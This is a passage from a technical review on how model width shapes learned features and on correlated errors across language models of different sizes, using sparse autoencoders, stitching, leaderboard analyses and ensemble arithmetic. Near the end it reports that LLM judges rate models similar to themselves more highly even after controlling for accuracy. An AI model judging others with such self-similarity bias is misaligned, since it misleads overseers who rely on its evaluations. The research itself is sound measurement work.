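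A sparse autoencoder trained on the original model's activations gives an estimate of how many features the model uses. This separate network rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, and researchers treat each direction as a feature. In the middle layer, the autoencoder found 28,665 features in use, about 218 of them active at a time. The formula above gives a critical width of 218 × ln(28,665/218) ≈ 1,065, just above the model's actual width. The theory fixes the critical width only up to a constant factor, so the closeness of these two widths means little.

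The students' predictions moved steadily towards the original's as width grew:

| Student width | Divergence from the original's predictions (nats per token) |
|---|---|
| 128 | 1.32 |
| 256 | 1.01 |
| 512 | 0.73 |
| 768 | 0.65 |
| 1,024 | 0.59 |

Even the student as wide as the original stayed 0.59 away, so much of the divergence has nothing to do with width.

Sarkar and Deka also trained simple classifiers on the activations to detect six properties of a text, such as whether it was French, legal or about sports. Accuracy at width 128 differed from the original model's by 1.3 points on average. For French, it was 98.9%, against 99.4% for the original. They conclude that narrow students keep the broad concepts and lose thousands of rare, fine-grained features. This test would have shown a loss of broad concepts, but the loss of rare features remains a conjecture. They calculated the figure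 of about 25,000 missing features at width 128 from the formula and did not check which features the student lacked.

### Adding features or separating them

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) compared language models of different sizes by searching for small groups of neurons that signal a given property. Some features acquired dedicated neurons only in larger models, and others split into finer features as models grew. Many stayed the same or appeared somewhat at random.

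*Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) compares pairs of models from the same family by learning a linear map from one model's activations to the other's. Feeding the activations of the smallest GPT-2 into the later layers of the next size up gave a loss of 3.08, close to the small model's own 3.07 and worse than the larger model's 2.77. The larger model's later layers could therefore use what the small model represented but could not make up for what was missing. Mapping the larger model's activations into the smaller one's dimensions and back raised its loss only to 2.81. For a pair of Gemma-2 models, the same round trip raised the loss from 2.36 to 2.66, so the extra dimensions there carried more information that affected the loss.

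They then tested which features transfer from the small GPT-2 to the larger one. For each sentence, a language model wrote variants with the same structure but a different meaning, such as "John fostered cats, dogs, and fish" for a sentence about buying fruit. A feature that responds to the last comma in a list fires on every variant, so they classed it as structural. A feature that responds to food fires on only some, so they classed it as semantic. Structural features transferred consistently, while most semantic features transferred either well or badly, with few in between.

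Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models use their extra dimensions mainly to represent more specific meanings. Their experiment cannot confirm this, because the features came from an autoencoder trained on the small model, so they don't include any that only the larger model has. The models also differ in depth.

Sparse autoencoders add a further difficulty because the features they learn depend on the random seed. According to *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), two autoencoders trained on Llama 3 8B with different seeds shared only 30% of their features. The overlap tended to be higher for smaller models. A feature that appears in a wide model's dictionary but not in a narrow one's may therefore reflect the autoencoder's seed rather than the model's width, and this risk grows with model size.

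One way around the problem is to train a single dictionary for several models. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) did this for four models of about a billion parameters from different families. The shared dictionary explained 96.6% as much variance as separate dictionaries did. This suggests that models with different widths can have largely the same features, although training rewarded the dictionary for matching their features. All four models were similar in size, so the result is little evidence about what a much wider model adds.

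Another way is to count features without matching them. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, take the share $p_i$ of total activation that each autoencoder feature accounts for and compute an effective number of features:

$$F=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big)$$

Four features with equal shares give F = 4, while shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% give about 2.6. Dividing F by the width gives the number of features per neuron. In toy models, where the true answer is known, the measure correlated with it at 0.94. If widening a layer mainly adds features, F should grow with width. If widening mainly separates existing features, F should stay about the same and the number of features per neuron should fall.

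Larger models may also use features differently without having more of them. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measured how long features stay active as a model processes text, and found that the median persistence score rose from 0.125 in Pythia-160M to 0.338 in Pythia-12B. The increase could come from larger models having more room to track long passages, but these models differ in depth as well as width.

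The evidence favours both kinds of change and suggests that rare and specific features benefit most. However, only the distillation experiment isolates the effect of width, and it did not track individual features.

### Storing, computing and finding features

A layer's capacity also depends on how the rest of the network recovers its features. Ignoring logarithmic factors, if k features are active at once, recovering all of them with one fixed linear map takes a width of nearly k², while a method that searches for the fewest features that explain the layer's activations needs a width of only about k. For 50 active features, these widths are about 2,500 and 50.

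Computing new features takes more width than storing them. In their survey, Shi and colleagues describe a proof about networks of fixed depth and precision that must be able to compute, for any chosen list of feature pairs, whether both features in each pair are active. Such a network of width m can handle at most on the order of m²/log m pairs, although a layer of that width could store exponentially many features. The limit does not apply to a network specialised for a single task.

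Discovering a feature can take even more width. Singh, De Llanza and Buckley (2026), in *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories*, study a task in which the input is D switches, each set to +1 or −1, and the answer is the product of k of them. With 100 switches and k = 3, there are 161,700 possible triples. Once the right triple is known, a network with a handful of units can compute the answer, however many other switches there are.

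A network that does not know the triple has to find it from noisy gradients. Unless its units start out responding to the input in enough different ways, the noise hides which switches matter. Singh and colleagues measure this variety as the effective width, which can never exceed the number of units. In their idealised two-layer setting, the requirement is

$$\text{effective width}\times\text{number of fresh examples}\;\approx\;D^{\,k-1}$$

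up to logarithmic factors. For k = 3, ten times as many switches need a hundred times as much width, data or combination of the two. A narrow network can make up for its size by seeing more examples, which resembles the slower learning of narrow networks in earlier experiments. A network that lacks a feature may thus have had room for it but never found it. In that case, a narrow network could hold the solution that a wide one discovered.

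### How this fits with infinite-width theory

Infinite-width theory also predicts that the loss gap falls as 1/width, but there the gap comes from random differences between finitely many units and persists at any finite width. In the toy model, the gap comes from features overlapping because they outnumber the dimensions. The minimum overlap, (n − m)/(m(n − 1)), reaches zero at m = n, when every feature can have its own direction. Liu and colleagues apply the first explanation to networks that are large for their task and the second to networks in which features far outnumber dimensions.

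The two accounts agree about representations where both apply. Suppose two inputs each have 50 active features, all of strength 1, with none in common. In the toy model, their similarity would be zero without interference, which gives it a typical size of √(2,500/m) at width m. That is 2.2 at width 512 and 0.8 at 4,096, while an input's similarity to itself is about 50. As width grows, the table of similarities between inputs (the feature kernel) approaches one that depends only on the features. Wide networks should therefore have matching kernels, as Vyas and colleagues found. Below the critical width, networks that leave out different features would have different kernels.

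Liu and Gore's formula conflicts with the matched runs of Vyas and colleagues over when width affects loss. The formula's width term does not depend on time, so the loss gap between two widths should stay the same throughout training. In the runs, the loss curves separated only later in training. Liu and Gore intend their formula only for large, well-trained models, so it could still hold at the end of much longer training. But the exponent varied from task to task in these runs, so no single universal exponent fits them.

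Results from ensembles are also hard to explain by superposition. Interference in the toy model depends on how each network arranges its directions, so averaging the readings of networks with different seeds should cancel much of it. Averaging four networks of width 512 would give a typical interference of 0.18, the same as one network of width 2,048. But most of the gap that Vyas and colleagues measured came from the bias of narrow width, which averaging does not remove. Superposition can explain that bias only through errors that all narrow networks share, such as leaving out the same rare features or lowering every reading with a negative $b_i$.

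If shared omissions are the cause, increasing width should change predictions most on inputs that contain rare features. Vyas and colleagues compared logits on too few words to detect this.

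## Agreement and shared errors among released models of different sizes

Released models rarely differ only in width. A larger model is usually deeper too, and it has often been trained on more text or fine-tuned differently. Correlations between released models therefore don't isolate the effect of width, but they do show whether larger and more capable models tend to give the same answers, and how often those shared answers are wrong.

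### How often two models give the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models on two public leaderboards. The Hugging Face data covered 349 models and 12,032 multiple-choice questions, most with ten options. The data from HELM, which Stanford runs, covered 71 models and 14,042 questions with four options.

Two accurate models often agree because both are right. The researchers therefore looked only at questions that both models got wrong, and counted how often the two chose the same wrong option. On average, pairs of models did so 42% of the time on the Hugging Face questions and 60% on HELM, compared with the 12.7% and 33% expected if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options.

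They then used a regression to estimate how this rate varies with each characteristic of a pair when the others stay fixed. Only the Hugging Face models had published sizes. The effects on that leaderboard were:

| Characteristic of the pair | Change in matching wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Same base architecture | +7.6 points |
| Same developer | +6.6 points |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 points |
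| Both models one standard deviation larger than average | +0.3 points |
| Sizes one standard deviation further apart | −2.2 points |

Model size adds almost nothing to agreement between models once accuracy is held fixed. However, larger models are usually more accurate, so controlling for accuracy also removes part of any effect of size. Whether two models are close in size also matters more for their agreement than how large they are.

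The 60,726 pairs come from only 349 models, each of which appears in 348 pairs, so treating the pairs as independent would make the estimates look more precise than they are. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore resamples whole models instead of pairs to estimate uncertainty.

In a third test, 20 models rated how well 60 résumés fit 30 job descriptions, and their deviations from human ratings were again strongly correlated. Kim and colleagues used the ratings to simulate 20 firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants. If the firms chose independently, 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none, although some of these applicants may have been poor candidates.

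### Agreement beyond what accuracy explains

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a measure called CAPA, which corrects for the agreement that accuracy alone produces:

$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the probability that the two models choose the same option, averaged over questions. It uses the probabilities the models give to every option, not only their top choices. The chance level $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the agreement of two independent models that give the right answer the same average probability as the real models do and spread the rest evenly over the wrong options. A score of 0 means chance agreement, and 1 is the maximum.

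For example, two models might give the same answer to 80% of four-option questions. If each is right 80% of the time and puts all its probability on one option, chance agreement is 0.8² + 0.2²/3 ≈ 0.65 and CAPA is 0.42. If each is right only half the time, CAPA is higher, at 0.70, because chance agreement is only 0.33.

Goel and colleagues split 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. Similarity rose with accuracy on both benchmarks. The trend was stronger in instruction-tuned models, which have had extra training to follow requests. Models were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so the researchers concluded that difficulty was not a significant cause of the trend.

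Differences in question difficulty alone can still produce a high score. Suppose two models each get 95% of easy questions and 45% of hard ones right, on a test with equal numbers of both. Their accuracy is 70%, so by chance they should be both right or both wrong on 58% of questions. If their mistakes are independent within each kind of question, they match on 90.5% of the easy ones and 50.5% of the hard ones, or 70.5% overall. Applying the same formula to whether the answers are right gives a score of 0.30, entirely because the questions differ in difficulty.

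*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalysed answers from the two leaderboards with a method from educational testing that estimates a difficulty for every answer option. Most of the excess correlation disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative.

The method infers a question's difficulty from the models' answers, so a weakness that all the models share can make a question look hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, those models looked independent of one another, but they looked correlated once the analysis included models from other developers. The researchers also proved that a flexible enough account of difficulty and ability can explain away any pattern of agreement.

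On the Hugging Face data, the models formed two clusters that matched their origins better than their strengths in particular subjects, so some shared structure remains. On HELM, Jo and colleagues could not determine whether the models err independently.

### Newer and more capable models

In *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026) studied a task without right answers, in which models and human readers picked out sentences from documents. In the median document, each picked 14 of 70 sentences. Two readers shared 4.1 picks and two models shared 8.7, compared with 2.8 expected by chance.

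After correction for sentence position and length, agreement was 0.056 between two models from 2024 and 0.178 between two from 2026. Agreement among the smallest models was 0.041, about the same as between two readers. Agreement rose with both size and recency, but more strongly with recency, which suggests that changes in training matter more than scale here.

In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77 over 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because even perfect forecasters all err in the same direction when an unlikely event happens. The human figures come from earlier research, so the comparison is not on the same questions.

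Two other studies found that the strongest models can differ most from the rest. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), most models had similar error patterns across 62 tasks, with an average correlation of 0.90, but the correlation between the two best models, Claude and Gemini, was only 0.12.

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) tested 12 models on commonsense questions with hidden traps. The five pairs with the most similar failures all came from a cluster of weaker open-weight models, and Claude Opus 4.7 was in all five of the least similar pairs. Accuracy may explain part of this. If two models fail independently, they will both miss the same 36% of questions when each fails 60%, but 1% when each fails 10%.

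Similarity therefore tends to rise with capability across large collections of models, but particular pairs of strong models can be exceptions.

### Why agreement is weak evidence when errors are shared

Suppose that five judges each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time, and that you follow the majority. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is right whenever at least three judges are:

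$$10\times0.8^3\times0.2^2+5\times0.8^4\times0.2+0.8^5\approx0.94$$

If all five judges always make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 80% of the time. In an intermediate case, the judges might all give the same answer on half of the questions and answer independently on the rest.

| Judges' mistakes | Majority is right | Judges are unanimous | Unanimous verdict is right |
|---|---|---|---|
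| Independent | 94% | 33% | 99.9% |
| Identical on half of the questions | 87% | 66% | 85% |
| Always identical | 80% | 100% | 80% |

Shared errors make unanimous verdicts more common and less reliable.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured shared errors among nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the majority view of 100 people was taken as correct. The panel was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, almost the same as its best member at 71.8%. A simulation with independent errors predicted about 94%. When all nine models agreed, they were right 91% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected if their errors were independent.

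With k judges whose errors have an average correlation φ, the number of independent votes they are worth is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\,\varphi}$$

The nine judges in Kohli's panel had a correlation of φ = 0.39, so they were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. At this correlation, adding more judges cannot raise that number above 1/0.39 ≈ 2.6.

Difficulty explained only about 7% of the panel's shortfall, which seems to contradict the reanalysis by Jo and colleagues. Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed about an item, while Jo and colleagues inferred it from the models' answers. The results could both be true if many items that people find clear are hard for most models.

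In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 330 competition mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 models failed the same 17 problems (5.2%), so no vote that selects one of their answers could score above 94.8%.

Correlations between pairs of models do not determine this ceiling. Suppose three models answer four equally common types of question. In one case, all three fail the first type, and each fails one other type alone. In another, none fails the first type, and each pair fails one of the others. In both cases, every model fails half of the questions and every pair jointly fails a quarter, as they would if their errors were independent. But all three fail together on 25% of questions in the first case and on none in the second. Chen fitted a statistical model to the pairwise correlations, and it predicted that all 67 models would fail together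 on 2.3% of problems, less than half the actual rate.

Shared errors can become rarer even as errors become more correlated. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the share of false claims that two models both accept as

$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the models' error rates on false claims and ρ is the correlation between their errors. With illustrative values:

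| Pair of models | Error rate of each | Correlation of errors | Both wrong | Share of one model's errors that the other repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 20% | 0.26 | 8.2% | 41% |
| Stronger | 10% | 0.50 | 5.5% | 55% |

The stronger pair makes fewer joint mistakes, but each model catches a smaller share of the other's mistakes.

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters, using simple classifiers to extract each model's verdict on a claim from its activations. Errors were less correlated between models from different families than between models from the same family (0.26 versus 0.36), but the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower (8.9% versus 9.8%). With a second type of classifier, that share was slightly higher for models from different families (8.9% versus 8.4%).

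Replacing one strong model with a mix of weaker ones may therefore do little good. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that using different algorithms for different decisions provides an informational advantage, provided the single algorithm they replace is only about as good as each of them.

### Steady answers that are still wrong

Less dependence on the seed does not by itself correct an error that every training run makes.

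*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) separates random scatter from bias by asking 15 small models for rough numerical estimates. When one model answered the same question several times, its answers scattered almost independently around their average. But different models' average errors on the same questions were correlated, at 0.64 to 0.67 on measures that limit the influence of extreme values. On one set of questions, averaging across models did not reduce their bias at all, whereas independent biases would have shrunk almost fourfold. Mistakes in the answer key were not the main cause of the shared bias.

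A larger model can also answer more consistently without being right more often. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 50 answers to each question from each of two models, GPT-4.1 and the smaller GPT-4.1 mini. On graduate-level science questions, an average of 89% of GPT-4.1's answers matched its most common one, compared with 82% for GPT-4.1 mini. That most common answer was correct 48% of the time for GPT-4.1 and 52% for GPT-4.1 mini. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed, the agreed answer was still wrong 48% of the time.

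Agreement still had a weak positive correlation with correctness for every model and benchmark. Ding's experiment does not directly measure seed dependence, because it varied the answers of one trained model, while a new seed produces a new model. In both cases, repetition shows only how much the answer varies. Checking whether the answer is right requires evidence from outside the model, such as a verified answer or a test that the answer must pass.

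### Small models as stand-ins for large ones

Researchers often run tests or study internal features on small models because they are cheaper. In the matched runs, loss curves and good training settings carried over between widths far better than the logits of narrow networks did late in training. A small model may therefore be a good guide to how a larger one will train but a poor guide to its output on a particular input.

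In regressions by Kim and colleagues on models from the Hugging Face leaderboard, two typical models with different developers and base architectures gave the same answer, right or wrong, to about 48% of questions. Agreement was 6.0 percentage points higher when the models shared an architecture and 5.3 points higher when they shared a developer. It fell by 1.8 points for each standard deviation of extra difference in size. A smaller model from the same family is therefore likely to be a better stand-in for a large model than an unrelated model of the same size.

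Very small models can also make different errors from larger ones. *ADAGE* (2026) tests analogies between proverbs with multiple-choice questions. The 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 chose wrong options that nearly matched the right one 16.2 points more often than unrelated options. The 270-million-parameter version spread its errors evenly, as random guessing would, so testing it would not reveal which wrong answers the larger model tends to choose.

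Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found a similar quirk when looking for groups of questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together. Apart from overall skill, the strongest pattern was a preference for certain answer letters, and it depended on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B. When Ali rotated the options, the pattern followed the letter instead of the question.

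The earlier comparisons of language models suggest that features for broad concepts and sentence structure carry over between model sizes better than features for specific meanings. It is therefore reasonable to develop an interpretability method on a small model, but researchers need to check whether a particular feature exists in the large model and has the same function there.

### What an upgrade changes for individual users

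An upgrade that raises average accuracy can still make some people's answers worse, as widening did for some images. Watson-Daniels and colleagues give the example of a classifier that improves from 90% to 91% accuracy, with a churn of anywhere from 1% to 19%. With two possible answers, the churn determines how many people gain and lose:

| Answers that change | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost |
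|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 0% |
| 5% | 3% | 2% |
| 10% | 5.5% | 4.5% |
| 19% | 10% | 9% |

At 10% churn, the new version misclassifies nine people whom the old one classified correctly for every eleven it newly classifies correctly. If the classifier assesses loan applications, the new version could refuse an applicant whom the old one would have approved.

Smaller models sometimes have knowledge that larger ones lack. Goel and colleagues trained models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on labels from models with 1 to 3 billion, across 15 language tasks. For comparison, they also trained the larger models on the true labels. On test questions that the small model got right and this comparison model got wrong, the larger model trained on the small model's labels was correct 42% of the time, so it had picked up some of the small model's knowledge. The gains from training on the small model's labels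 were larger when the small and large models' mistakes overlapped less.

Using another language model to judge an upgrade can hide both gains and losses. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for others. This method underrates models that are more accurate than the judge, because it marks correct answers wrong whenever the judge got the question wrong. It also overrates less accurate models that share the judge's mistakes.

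Goel and colleagues had language models judge written answers without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the two models it judged scored 41% and 51% on multiple-choice versions of the questions. All nine judges tended to give higher ratings to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

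Switching to a larger model may also change how serious the remaining mistakes are. *ERRORQUAKE* (2026) found that larger open-weight models made fewer small slips, but that severe fabrications made up a larger share of their errors. The pattern was stronger with human ratings than with ratings by a language model. With the language model's ratings, it weakened enough after controlling for the models' error rates that it could have been chance, and it reversed under a different cutoff for which errors to count. The evidence is too fragile to show that larger models make worse mistakes, but a lower error rate alone does not rule this out.
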